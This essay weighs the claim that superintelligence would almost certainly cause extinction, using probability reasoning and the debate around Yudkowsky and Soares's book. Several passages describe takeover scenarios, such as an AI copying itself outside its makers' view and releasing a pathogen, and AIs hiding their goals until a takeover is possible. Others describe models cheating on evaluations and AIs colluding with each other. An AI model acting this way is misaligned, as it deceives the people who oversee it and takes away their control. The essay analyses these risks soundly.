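# Would Building Artificial General Intelligence Almost Certainly Kill Everyone? How to Judge Claims of Unavoidable Doom

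## What exactly is being claimed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task. Nobody has built a superintelligence, but the heads of some AI companies openly plan to. Some people who study the prospect believe it could kill everyone, and a few think it almost certainly would. Many of their colleagues accept the danger but doubt that anyone can be so sure of the outcome, and others consider the danger remote.

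*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) is the best-known statement of the near-certain view. Yudkowsky and Soares write that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with methods and an understanding of AI at all like today's, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die." They add that they are not exaggerating. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and Nate Soares is its president.

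Their claim is about superintelligence, and repeating it as a claim about AGI changes it. Kraus (2025) notes in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book, that the two men avoid the term AGI because people disagree so much about what it means. In most extinction arguments, AGI is a stage on the way to superintelligence, since AI that does research as well as people do could help build something much stronger.

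The usual worry is misalignment, meaning an AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend and would not accept. Engineers train a modern AI system rather than writing it line by line. An algorithm adjusts billions of numbers until the system's output scores well, but nobody can tell from the finished numbers what the system will aim at in a new situation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that an AI could come into conflict with people without any malice, because gaining resources or staying switched on might help it achieve even an ordinary objective. The paper adds that a capable AI need not behave this way.

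Nearly everyone in this argument talks in probabilities, but there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate them. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts these probabilities with John Graunt's 1662 calculation, from London's parish death records, that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could redo his sums. The probabilities people give for AI are instead credences. A credence is the probability a person gives to a statement, given what they know, and a person's credence that AI will cause extinction or some comparable catastrophe is called their p(doom). As the introductory article *What is "p(doom)"?* explains, someone with a p(doom) of 20% means that they would consider 4 to 1 against roughly fair odds, much as a fan might set odds on a match between two teams that have never met.

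One way to judge credences is by their calibration, meaning how well the probabilities a person states match how often the predicted things happen. As a guest on a Future of Life Institute podcast put it, about fifty of a hundred things predicted at 50% should come true. A forecaster who calls many things 99% likely and then sees many of them fail is badly calibrated and will mislead listeners. Good calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful, because anyone can achieve it by answering 50% to everything. It is harder to give high and low probabilities and be right about as often as they imply.

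### Event, condition, date and strength

Two people's p(doom) figures can match even when they disagree about nearly everything, or differ widely when they agree. This usually happens because they haven't said which event they mean, on what condition, by what date, or how strongly they mean it.

Some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others, as Scribner (2026) notes in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. Sienicki and Sienicki define three outcomes more exactly. Extinction means that no member of *Homo sapiens* survives. Irreversible collapse means that humanity has permanently lost the capacity to rebuild a viable civilization, though some people may survive. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity has lost any real influence over its long-term future and any realistic way of regaining it,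 though people may remain alive and even prosperous. A pandemic or war that killed a billion people but left the rest able to recover would be dreadful, but it would not meet any of these definitions.

A good argument that AI will take control away from people is only part of an argument that it will kill them all. People live on every continent, in very different circumstances, and some of them might adapt to almost anything, so an argument for extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and recovery would all fail. Conversely, someone who expects a superintelligence to kill almost everyone but keep a few thousand people for study can truthfully report an extinction risk near zero, which would mislead most listeners.

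The condition causes even more confusion. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing assuming that another has happened. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a conditional claim about what happens if somebody builds such an AI. How likely anybody is to build it is a separate and largely political question.

Take an invented forecaster, Ana, who agrees with the book that superintelligence built by present methods would be 95% likely to kill everyone. She also thinks there is a fair chance that governments will step in. Her view of this century might look like this:

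| What happens | Chance | Risk of extinction if it does | Share of the total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone builds superintelligence by roughly present methods | 40% | 95% | 38% |
| Someone builds it later, by methods that people understand much better | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| The world stops, and nobody builds it | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| All cases together | 100% | | 40% |

Ana can say both "95%" and "40%" without contradicting herself, because the first is her estimate for the top case and the second is her overall risk. If she loses faith in governments and moves 30 points from the bottom case to the top one, her overall risk rises to about 69%, though she has learned nothing new about AI. A second forecaster, Ben, is sure that somebody will build superintelligence and thinks it 40% likely to kill everyone, so his overall risk is the same as Ana's original 40%. But two-thirds of Ana's original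 chance of survival comes from the possibility that the world stops before building superintelligence, while Ben expects no halt and thinks superintelligence would more likely than not leave people alive.

Yudkowsky himself dislikes p(doom) as a topic of conversation, partly because people with the same number may have very different pictures of the world, and he wants any such number to depend on what people do. The LessWrong post that reproduces his complaint, *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, asks people to at least separate the risk of building superintelligence soon with present techniques from the risk all things considered. One commenter there objected that the techniques will have changed by the time anyone builds it, so a figure for present ones may greatly overstate the danger. That is a fair worry about the book's wording, because how much of the future its claim covers depends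 on how broadly one reads "anything remotely like" today's methods.

Yudkowsky and Soares also say that the situation is "not hopeless", since people can still prevent the creation of superintelligence. So the book's claim is compatible with an overall risk well under 95%. Yudkowsky has at times been gloomier. Kraus recalls him telling the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. As Kraus reports it, that prediction is unconditional. This makes it bolder than the book's claim, because it also requires that people will not stop superintelligence from being built.

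The book predicts that someone will build superintelligence at some point but doesn't say when. A person who expects it around 2100 could agree with the whole book and still put the chance of extinction by 2035 below 1%. By contrast, in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers mentions a 30% chance that AI kills everyone within five years. He doesn't adopt this view himself, but says it is not an extreme position in some circles. Anyone who does hold it is forecasting how fast the technology will develop as well as what its effects will be, and could be wrong about either.

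The last thing to specify is the claim's strength. "AI could kill everyone" is true whether the chance is one in ten thousand or nine in ten, so it commits a speaker to very little. "Probably" is better, but people use the word for quite different numbers, so a rough range of percentages is more informative. Yudkowsky and Soares did not intend the "will die" in their book's title to convey complete certitude, as they explain in an online supplement, *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* They liken the title to what one might say on seeing a friend lift a vial of poison. They still call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. A workable floor for that sort of language is 95%, or odds of 19 to 1. The near-certainty claim is then that extinction is at least about 95% likely if anyone builds superintelligence by anything like present methods.

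### Why 90% and 99% are far apart

Odds make the differences between probabilities near 100% easier to see. A 90% credence in doom means odds of 9 to 1, while 99% means 99 to 1 and 99.9% means 999 to 1. If a thousand civilizations each built a superintelligence in the way ours might, someone who says 90% would expect about a hundred of them to survive, someone who says 99% would expect ten, and someone who says 99.9% would expect one.

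The steps also require a lot of evidence. Moving from even odds (50%) to 9 to 1 (90%) takes evidence that multiplies the odds by nine. Moving from there to 99 to 1 (99%) takes a further factor of eleven, so the last nine percentage points require slightly more evidence than the forty before them. Moving from 99% to 99.9% takes about another factor of ten. An argument strong enough to justify 90% confidence can therefore be far too weak to justify 99.9%.

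High estimates are also fragile because a small oversight can change the odds a lot. Suppose someone has overlooked a route to survival worth three percentage points. If they put the chance of doom at 90%, it drops to 87%, and the odds go from 9 to 1 to a little under 7 to 1, which hardly alters their view. If they put it at 99.9%, it drops to 96.9%, and the odds fall from 999 to 1 to about 31 to 1.

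These gaps exist between real estimates. Yudkowsky gave Roose a figure of 99.5%, or odds of 199 to 1. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has given 99.99%, or odds of 9,999 to 1, which are about fifty times higher. Both men are nearly certain, but a reader could find the case for one figure persuasive and the case for the other absurd.

### The charge of overconfidence

Yudkowsky and Soares think extinction is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks the risk is substantial but uncertain, and calls his estimate of 10% to 20% a gut feeling. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, thinks the risk is low, "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", though he also says any estimate is a wild guess. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, declines to give a number because he isn't very confident in his answer and thinks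 that asking for off-the-cuff figures makes them seem more important than they are.

A high-school calculus and statistics teacher put the complaint against the near-certain camp very plainly in a post on LessWrong, an online forum where people have argued over AI risk for many years. He began by saying that he had no qualifications. He thought the general public was obviously underestimating the danger, called misaligned AI the largest existential threat there is, and said that he was frightened. He believed there was a serious chance that it would kill him and a more serious one that it would kill his daughter. But he could not accept a probability of doom above 50% in the next fifty years or so, because he thought the system was too complex, and the reasoning had too many links that might each fail, for anybody to be so sure.

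His position is appealing, but it needs to be defined as carefully as the one it attacks. The post starts with a period of fifty years and ends with a hundred. His threshold is 50%, but halfway through he asks how anyone could be 90% sure that a superintelligence "will end with us dead". He is therefore objecting both to high estimates of the risk over the coming decades and to high confidence that a superintelligence, once built, would kill us. The first objection doesn't apply to Ana, whose overall risk is 40%, but the second does. Only the second applies to what Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in their book.

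The 50% bar is also demanding. Someone who puts the risk at 60% is far from certain, and it isn't obvious why complexity alone should rule out a probability slightly above 50% but not one slightly below. Sempere (2023), in *my highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk*, makes a narrower complaint that is easier to defend. He considers the risk from AGI important but not certain or close to certain, and thinks something is going wrong when people treat it as nearly certain. A reader could accept this and still put the risk at 70%.

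Optimists can also be accused of overconfidence. One reply to the teacher reversed his opening sentence to say that people who give humanity a better than even chance of surviving seem overconfident, because any survival plan also has many parts that could fail. The writer didn't endorse this argument, but used it to show that the same reasoning can be used against optimists. Kraus, who finds Yudkowsky's confidence premature, also says it is "far too early for skeptics to declare victory." Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% is claiming 999 to 1 odds that things will turn out well, and needs as much evidence as a pessimist who puts it at 99.9%.

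On his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander responded to a commenter who had almost completely ruled out human-level AI. He wrote that being so confident meant believing one could write a million sentences predicting trends in a notoriously difficult field, enough to fill *War and Peace* twenty-seven times, and make almost no mistakes.

Optimists need to state their condition as well. A person may put the overall risk at 2% because they think a superintelligence would be easy to control, or because they expect governments to see the danger and ban building one. Someone with the second view could agree with Yudkowsky and Soares about everything except whether governments will act in time.

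## The argument that extinction is nearly certain

Yudkowsky and Soares published their case in September 2025 as a short book for the general public. Much of it consists of parables and analogies, and one of its three parts is a story about an imagined AI named Sable. The argument underneath has five premises:

1. Engineers grow an AI by training it. They don't design its mind, and they can't read its goals off the finished numbers.
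2. Training doesn't reliably give the AI the goals its makers intended.
3. Most goals leave no room for people once something far more capable than people pursues them.
4. An AI that capable would win a conflict with humanity.
5. There is no second try. Whatever makes the AI safe has to work the first time the AI is strong enough to kill everyone.

The first premise only supports the second. Growing an AI, rather than writing it line by line, makes its goals harder to choose and check, but engineers could still give a hand-written program the wrong goals, or happen to grow an AI with the right ones. The conclusion depends on each of premises two through five. If training does give the AI the right goals, or its wrong goals leave people somewhere to live, or people can beat it, then somebody survives. The fifth premise matters because engineers who are bad at instilling goals today might learn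 from their failures on weaker systems and solve the problem before anyone builds a superintelligence.

The conclusion doesn't depend on other ideas that people associate with the book. The AI needn't be conscious, hate anyone, or use a particular weapon. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) who defends the book, agrees that its core argument doesn't depend on how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

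### Training and goals

Hardly anyone disputes that engineers grow modern AI. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment (the effort to give AI the goals its makers intend), thinks the book overstates the importance of this. In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* he points out that Microsoft Windows has tens of millions of lines of code and that nobody fully understands it, yet people can still shape it. He also thinks developers control a model far better than parents control a child. ChatGPT sometimes gives wrong answers, but it doesn't do the equivalent of a child becoming an artist when the parents wanted a doctor. This fairly describes products people use every day, but it is about how a model behaves, and the second premise is about the model's goals.

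In *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to steer toward?*, the book's online supplement illustrates the difference with a hypothetical AI trained to paint a barn red. Its engineers score only its behavior, so training can favor any inner drive that leads to a red barn. The AI might end up liking smooth arm movements, approving looks, or bright colors, and most likely it would end up liking a mix of such things. While it paints barns, nobody can tell which of these it likes. If it became much smarter, it might find ways to satisfy those likings that have nothing to do with barns.

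Evolution is the book's main illustration. Natural selection favored ancestors who left more descendants. Liking sex and rich food used to go along with surviving and having children, so people evolved to like those things rather than to care above all about leaving descendants. Once people were clever enough, they invented contraception and ice cream, which satisfy those desires without helping them survive or have children. The fear is that a superintelligence will similarly find new ways to satisfy whatever drives training happened to leave in it.

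Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, think evolution is the wrong comparison for AI training. They run Mechanize, a company that automates work. They point out that natural selection acts only on the genome, which holds very little of the information in a brain and nothing that an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the algorithm that trains a neural network, adjusts every number in the network directly. Evolution is therefore more like training one algorithm that then trains another, and it would be unsurprising if the second turned out oddly. They prefer to compare AI training with a person's upbringing. Someone raised in a culture where everybody considers lending at interest immoral will very probably consider it immoral too.

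The difference they describe is real, and it weakens the analogy. But fine control over an AI's numbers doesn't yet give developers control over its goals, because the score behind each adjustment still measures only behavior. Harms notes that the barn example doesn't involve evolution, so the objection doesn't apply to it. The comparison with upbringing is also imperfect, because a child starts with a human brain and is already inclined to care what its family thinks. An AI starts with neither, although it learns from an enormous amount of human writing. Even a successful upbringing can have odd results. For example, medieval merchants who accepted that charging interest was a sin drew up contracts that paid it under other names.

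Bentham's Bulldog, a blogger whose review of the book Harms answered at length, thinks alignment may well happen by default. Companies already train models on human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training pushes the first model toward answers that the second scores highly. He expects that with enough of this training, developers will probably get a model they like. Trainers have advantages that evolution lacked, since they want good behavior in unfamiliar situations and can train for it in many different settings. They can also check the results during training, somewhat as animal breeders do.

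He asked which AI behavior is supposed to correspond to liking sex. Harms listed several, including being polite, refusing to reproduce copyrighted material, telling people what they want to hear, and ending a reply with a question. Each tends to go with good scores in training, and each would be bad for a superintelligence to want for its own sake.

Harms grants that human foresight is an important difference and offers some hope, but he doubts that developers will have enough of it. Humans evolved without training on contraception, and developers would have to prepare an AI for technologies that don't exist yet. He imagines a digital copy of a person who has edited their own mind to want only to accumulate money by working as an accountant. Practically nothing in an AI's training bears on the right way to treat such a being. He also thinks human feedback teaches an AI to please its raters,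 so an AI trained this way by slaveholders would have learned to argue for slavery. A reader then pointed out that Bentham's Bulldog had probably meant ordinary alignment methods in general, not only human feedback, and Harms conceded that much of this part of his reply might miss the point.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith, who has written at length on AI risk, says he thinks the concern about alien motives has real force but is less worried by it than Yudkowsky and Soares are. The barn example supports taking the concern seriously, because it shows that good behavior in training is compatible with many different goals. But extinction is nearly certain only if training hardly ever produces a goal people could live with, and we can't infer how often it does from either the barn example or evolution.

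### Whether strange goals leave room for people

Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence with strange goals would be dangerous, even though plenty of people with strange goals are not, because it could act on them so thoroughly. People use land, energy and raw materials that it could use for its own goals, and they might try to switch it off. Harms adds that ordinary training could encourage an AI to grab resources. An AI that runs short of time or computing power is more likely to fail at most training tasks, so one that generalizes from this experience may come to want safety, knowledge and power for their own sake.

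Bentham's Bulldog accepts that some misalignment may remain but expects it to fall well short of catastrophe. He argues that developers can punish attempts to harm people much more heavily than other faults, and should then expect no such attempts. Harms replies that developers can punish only what an AI does in training, and he doubts that anyone has trained models on simulated takeovers. Smarter AIs will also be harder to fool with a simulation. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organization METR, describes models that cheat more on evaluations and are learning to notice them.

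Harms thinks it may be possible to build an AI that wants only limited things and won't fight for more, and he researches this. But nobody yet has a method that guarantees it, and he expects some companies to push for agents that are as effective as possible, which he thinks will make the agents ambitious.

Yudkowsky and Soares base part of the book's case on counting possible goals. They argue that many goals could make an AI enjoy playing a friendly role, and that most of these would have deadly results if a powerful AI pursued them hard. Barnett and colleagues reply with the example of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. Most of the possible goals that involve sharing cookies aren't generous either, they say, and one is to poison everybody, but it would be silly to suspect the coworker without specific evidence. Barnett and colleagues are right that counting goals doesn't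 give their probabilities, because training doesn't pick goals at random. But people trust coworkers after long experience of human beings, and nobody has such experience of superintelligences. The probability of deadly goals depends on what training tends to produce, which is the question the second premise left open.

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* disputes something more basic, Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of intelligence as predicting the world and steering it. Under that definition, anything intelligent enough will try to shape the world. The review objects that an economist can understand markets without directing them, and a map program can predict a traffic jam but can't clear it. That is true, but Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't depend on the definition. It requires only that somebody builds AI that steers, and companies are doing so because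 agents that carry out long tasks are useful and profitable.

### Whether people could win

Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. The switches in a computer chip flip far faster than neurons fire, an AI could copy itself within minutes, and it might use undiscovered science. They think we can predict that humanity would lose without predicting the AI's moves, just as we can predict that a strong chess program will win without knowing how. In the book's story, the AI Sable steals a copy of itself and runs it where nobody is watching. It gets into biological laboratories, starts a pandemic and makes itself far more intelligent. It then invents microscopic factories that reproduce themselves, and covers the Earth with power plants.

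Kraus regards the outcome as an open question, because intelligence isn't the same as power. Each obstacle Sable gets past is a point where people might have stopped it. Sable begins thinking in a language its makers can barely understand, and more careful makers would treat that as a warning. Companies could guard their models better, and laboratories could do the same with their pathogens. Cheap, fast language models could search everything an AI writes and remembers for signs of a plot. Inventing self-reproducing factories might also be slow, especially for an AI only moderately better than people. By then there could be billions of other capable AIs, some of which might try to stop any single one from taking over.

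The book and its supplement argue that a superintelligence would learn more from existing data, simulate what it could, build large margins of error into its designs, and use its first experiments to make faster laboratories. They add that people wouldn't know how to steer the other AIs either. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, argues that several superintelligences would make a deal with each other and have no reason to spare the Earth in it. Kraus doubts this because widespread collusion might fail even if the AIs aren't perfectly aligned.

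Harms thinks people debating exotic weapons overlook how ordinary a defeat could be. AIs that couldn't invent anything remarkable could still use robots with guns. If they wanted to avoid bloodshed, they could offer people something more fun than sex and wait for humanity to die out.

Reason points to another obstacle, which is that markets, societies and ecosystems are too complex for anyone to predict in detail and would resist an AI's attempts to steer them. A superintelligence would therefore certainly make mistakes, but it wouldn't need to forecast everything accurately to defeat humanity. People have driven many species extinct without understanding the ecosystems those species lived in.

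The defenses Kraus lists look well worth having against an AI somewhat better than the best human experts. But the book is about an AI smarter than all of humanity combined, and it is hard to name a defense that would hold against that for long. His objections are therefore strongest against an earlier step in the argument, the claim that a misaligned AI would reach that level before anyone noticed and stopped it.

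### The single try

Yudkowsky and Soares call the gap between "before" and "after" the central difficulty. "Before" is the period when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction, and "after" is when it could do both, so it must never try. Engineers can test their ideas only in the first period, but the ideas have to work in the second. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, from the online supplement, they imagine someone who is considering making a coworker named Bob dictator of the country and tries him out first as mock dictator of the town. The trial is little guide to how he would rule the country, because Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up. Similarly, an AI with a real chance of seizing power would face different choices from an AI in a laboratory.

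Yudkowsky's post adds two examples from spaceflight. NASA built the Mars Observer probe with good physics, careful tests and experience from earlier missions, but lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter orbit. The likely cause was fuel and oxidizer vapor that had leaked and built up over eleven months in space, which no test on Earth had reproduced. The Viking 1 lander's engineers had foreseen that something might go wrong and had arranged to send it software updates by radio. In November 1982, an update meant to protect its battery overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and nobody could contact the lander again.

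Barak thinks AI abilities grow continuously rather than in a single leap. In his version, Bob works as an intern, then as a senior employee, then perhaps as mayor of a town, and he would have to seem perfectly helpful until the day he became dictator. Barak expects to see increasingly large failures long before any could kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues make a similar point with Microsoft, which can't take over the world even though nobody could easily switch it off. They argue that AIs will also spend time in that middle range, where developers can find and fix faults, as engineers did with cars and aircraft.

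Yudkowsky replied under Barak's post that methods that work on one side of the gap still have to work on the other, even if the move across is continuous. A commenter described one way they might not. Suppose AIs that want power can reliably hide that desire once they pass some level of ability, X, but can take over only at a much higher level, Y. If they cooperate, those above X will wait until a takeover is possible. Researchers can then catch and study only the ones below X, but their methods have to keep working up to Y. Barak thinks this is unlikely, because an early model would have to care about nothing except a takeover by its successors and hide this flawlessly while still failing at other tasks.

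The two sides disagree about how much developers can learn from early experiments, though neither claims that these experiments are useless or that they guarantee success. Replies to Yudkowsky's post quote Carlsmith and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who hold that developers can learn a lot from failures that don't kill everyone. Yudkowsky answers that they won't learn enough, but as one reader noted, his post has no argument that establishes how much they will learn. Having only one try doesn't settle whether it will fail. Yudkowsky uses the example of the Maginot Line, the French border forts that German troops avoided in 1940 by coming through the Ardennes forest. Another reader pointed out that the Germans also had only one try, and theirs worked. The danger of a single try comes from making it with a poor understanding of the problem, which is how Yudkowsky sees AI research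 today.

The risk also depends on how long people have to work with AIs at about human level. One commenter on *The Problem*, a summary of MIRI's case, thought that three years of such work would make a takeover roughly a third as likely. Kraus thinks the best hope may be to use these AIs to speed up alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI clever enough to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell good solutions from bad ones. Harms adds that checking most of a solution isn't enough, just as understanding 90% of a proof doesn't make the theorem 90% likely to be true. Anyone who is nearly certain of extinction has to think it very unlikely that an AI could be both clever enough to have useful ideas and aligned well enough not to murder anyone, but Kraus still finds such an AI hard to rule out.

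Kraus also asks what else will happen before superintelligence. In the story, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, when it finishes training. Yet its makers do no real safety testing, there are no meaningful regulations, and nobody suspects an AI when the plague breaks out. Kraus finds this combination implausible. Contrary to the story, outside researchers do test leading models, but according to Axios, they often have to share a single limited connection to a model and can't finish thorough tests before its release.

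Bentham's Bulldog expects near-misses to frighten people into shutting dangerous AI down, much as the Chernobyl disaster turned countries against nuclear power. Harms points out that people would have to notice the danger, band together, win, and then maintain a ban on a technology that already exists. He thinks governments would be more likely to close civilian projects and race one another with their own. Even a successful ban would not refute the claim that extinction is nearly certain, because that claim is about what happens if such AI is built.

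### If most of the arguments fail

Kendiukhov (2025), in *The statement "IABIED" is true* (IABIED stands for the book's title), thinks the title would still be true even if more than 95% of the book's specific arguments were wrong. His reason is that people have to solve many hard, independent problems quickly and at the same time. If failure at any one of them is fatal, showing that most of the problems aren't real would not make people safe.

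If one supporting argument fails, the others may still show that extinction is nearly certain. But the conclusion also depends on premises that must all be true. For example, if a misaligned AI couldn't defeat humanity, it wouldn't kill everyone, however many ways there are to misalign it. The remaining supporting arguments also have to be strong enough. If nineteen out of twenty fail, the last one has to justify near-certainty alone. And if the same person made all twenty, the nineteen failures are a reason to check the last one again.

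There may also be routes to extinction that bypass some of the premises. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort the possibilities by who, if anyone, means to kill. They illustrate each with a story:

| Who intends to kill | What happens in the story |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots dominate the economy and politics, solar panels replace farmland because they are more profitable, and people starve |
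| States | Rival countries program drone fleets to answer any border violation, and the exchanges grow into a global war |
| Institutions | A robotics company fighting governments releases a lethal pathogen and keeps the vaccine for its own staff |
| Individuals | Terrorists rehearse an attack in simulated worlds until they have removed its weak points |
| AI systems | AIs win a war, build an economy that needs no people, and use the survivors as raw material |

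Only the last story resembles the book's argument. An AI that did exactly what its users wanted could still help bring about the middle three, so even if people solved misalignment completely, they could still die. Harms makes the same point about misuse and counts it in favor of the book's title, though he admits this comes close to changing the subject.

The classification doesn't measure how likely these futures are. It covers every case because any killing of everyone must be intended by somebody or by nobody. Dividing the cases more finely would produce ten routes without adding any danger. Critch and Tsimerman present the stories as possibilities that people can avoid. They also count events that kill "almost all" humans, and in the pathogen story only most people die, which falls short of extinction.

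### Possible, likely and nearly certain

One plausible route is enough to show that extinction could happen, and some of the praise for the book supports only that possibility. In an endorsement on MIRI's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies release day* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, calls the book a thought-provoking scenario of how AI's risks "could drastically transform the world."

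Showing that extinction is likely takes a stronger argument, because the four necessary premises must together be more probable than not. Informed people disagree about how well training instils goals and how much of what developers learn from weak systems will carry over to strong ones. For extinction to be nearly certain, almost every hope of avoiding it has to fail. It must be very improbable that ordinary training produces goals people can live with, that weaker AIs help to solve alignment, or that early failures lead to repairs in time. Yudkowsky and Soares reply to each of these hopes, but showing that a hope might fail doesn't show that it almost certainly will. One reader of Yudkowsky's post on the single try complained that he was arguing that AI safety could be incredibly hard, which is a much less extreme position than the one he seems to hold. Another answered that Yudkowsky has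 spent about two decades checking whether it really is that hard, and has given his reasons elsewhere.

Harms says much the same about the book. He attributes Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism to many years of looking for solutions and finding none, experience that a reader can't get from a short introduction. He thinks a non-expert who finishes the book as pessimistic as they are is probably making a mistake, because after any single book on a wild and controversial topic "you should not wind up extremely confident." He also thinks anyone who believes building superintelligence would carry less than a 5% chance of doom is either overconfident or uninformed.

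## What uncertainty about the future does to the claim

Many people doubt the near-certain view without examining its premises, because they think the future is too hard to predict for anyone to be 95% sure what a superintelligence would do. The economist Tyler Cowen (2023) makes a well-known version of this objection in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*. He writes that nobody at the start of the printing press had any real idea of the changes it would bring, which included both the scientific revolution and the writings of Lenin and Hitler. Nobody foresaw what fire or fossil fuels would do either. He recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, which in his view makes every specific scenario, including extinction, pretty unlikely.

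Cowen also has a theory about how people come to believe in doom. Destroying something is easier than creating it, so anyone who imagines the future from scratch will find it easier to describe how everything ends than how a complicated world keeps going, and will get gloomier the longer they talk about it.

Scott Alexander replied on his later blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution). The fallacy is to reason that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Suppose astronomers spot a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. Nobody could say what would happen next, and hardly anybody would find that reassuring. Alexander lists possible explanations, such as that the aliens are scientists or missionaries, or that they want to buy some uranium and leave. If killing everyone is one of a hundred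 entries on such a list, that doesn't make it 1% likely. Otherwise, someone could halve the danger just by thinking of another hundred possibilities.

Cowen never says that AI will be fine, and he has funded some work on alignment. He spends much of his essay arguing that the calm of recent decades is ending whether or not people build AI, so refusing to build it wouldn't keep us safe. But he mistakenly treats extinction as one scenario among many. A great many scenarios lead to extinction or to survival, and each of them can be very unlikely whichever outcome is more probable overall. Yudkowsky and Soares can even agree with him about the scenarios. They write in *Resources for Part II*, from their book's online supplement, that their story about the AI Sable "isn't a prediction" and that the future could go many other ways.

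His remark about storytelling is more useful. If stories of destruction are easier to tell, people should discount how convincing they find them. A vivid story is poor evidence that the risk is high, though the risk may still be high.

The rest of the objection counts against any confident forecast, including an optimistic one, because a person who knows little about the future should widen their range of estimates in both directions. *Overconfident Pessimism*, a post on LessWrong, describes scientists who agree that the future is very hard to predict and then say that some difficult technology is more than fifty years away. It quotes Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that man would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew two years later.

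### Why ignorance doesn't supply a number

Knowing nothing about whether extinction will happen doesn't by itself justify a probability of 50%, because the possibilities can be divided in many ways. Alexander suggests 50% for a statement we are totally uncertain about, such as whether "bloxors" are "greeblic". That is harmless with made-up words, which give a reader no other way to divide up the possibilities.

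In the discussion under the high-school teacher's 2022 post, one commenter argued that when AI transforms the world all bets are off, so humanity's chance of survival is 50/50. Another showed how easily the same reasoning gives other answers. Instead of splitting the future into "survives" and "doesn't", one can treat every possible number of survivors as equally likely, or give each person a separate coin toss. A believer in doom can play too, by treating every possible goal for an AI as equally likely and noting that few of them have any place for people. With today's population of about 8 billion, the results look like this:

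| What one treats as equally likely | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Humanity survives, or it doesn't | 1 in 2 |
| Every number of survivors from 0 to 8 billion | About 1 in 8 billion |
| Life or death for each person separately | A decimal point followed by about 2.4 billion zeros, then a 1 or so |
| Every possible goal an AI might have | Close to 100%, if few goals leave room for people |

All of these start from the same ignorance. The answer depends entirely on what we choose to count, and our ignorance is no reason to count one thing rather than another.

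In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes a reporter who asked a man in the street about his odds of winning a new Australian lottery. "Fifty-fifty," he said, "either I win or I don't." The man should have counted combinations of balls. Yudkowsky calls "you won't win" an antiprediction, a statement that sounds like a bold forecast but only declines to bet on one narrow possibility. He thinks "aliens won't have a sense of humor" is another. People hear it as a specific claim because every mind they know has a sense of humor, but to him it only means that the aliens are not among the small fraction of possible minds that have one.

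The near-certainty claim has a similar appeal. "It won't happen to want a world with us in it" sounds like modesty about alien minds, yet it implies that we're doomed. But training doesn't pick goals at random, the way a lottery machine draws numbers with every combination equally likely. One reader of the 2008 post replied that a trait useful to humans may be useful to many kinds of mind, so humor in aliens wouldn't be so strange. Another said that describing a space of possible minds doesn't show which of them anyone could build.

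Yudkowsky also applied the method to the speed of AI progress. He measured time in steps of computation, on a scale where each mark is ten times the last. The gap between a week and a century is narrow on that scale, so he reasoned that a rapidly self-improving AI would probably take either less than a week or more than a century to go from below human ability to far above it. He called this a naive version of the argument. Someone equally uninformed who counted in ordinary years would get a very different answer, because nearly all of a century comes after its first week.

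The same post makes a sounder point about disjunctions, claims of the form "this or that or the other". A disjunction is more probable than any one of its parts, even though a speaker who offers several possibilities seems less sure than one who tells a single story. "The AI would find some way to win" is a disjunction, so it can be likely even if each particular way is unlikely. A reader complained, though, that Yudkowsky kept arguing that an explosive takeoff was possible and treating those arguments as proof that it was inevitable.

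### Predicting the end without the path

A better defense of the near-certain view is the comparison with chess, where the result can be easy to predict even when the moves aren't. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky explains that he couldn't guess Garry Kasparov's next move. His guesses for Kasparov would be the same as for a lesser grandmaster, since in both cases he could only look for the best move he could find himself. He would still expect Kasparov to beat the grandmaster. Similarly, if a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know, you can't say which way the car will turn at the next junction, but you can be fairly sure where it will end up.

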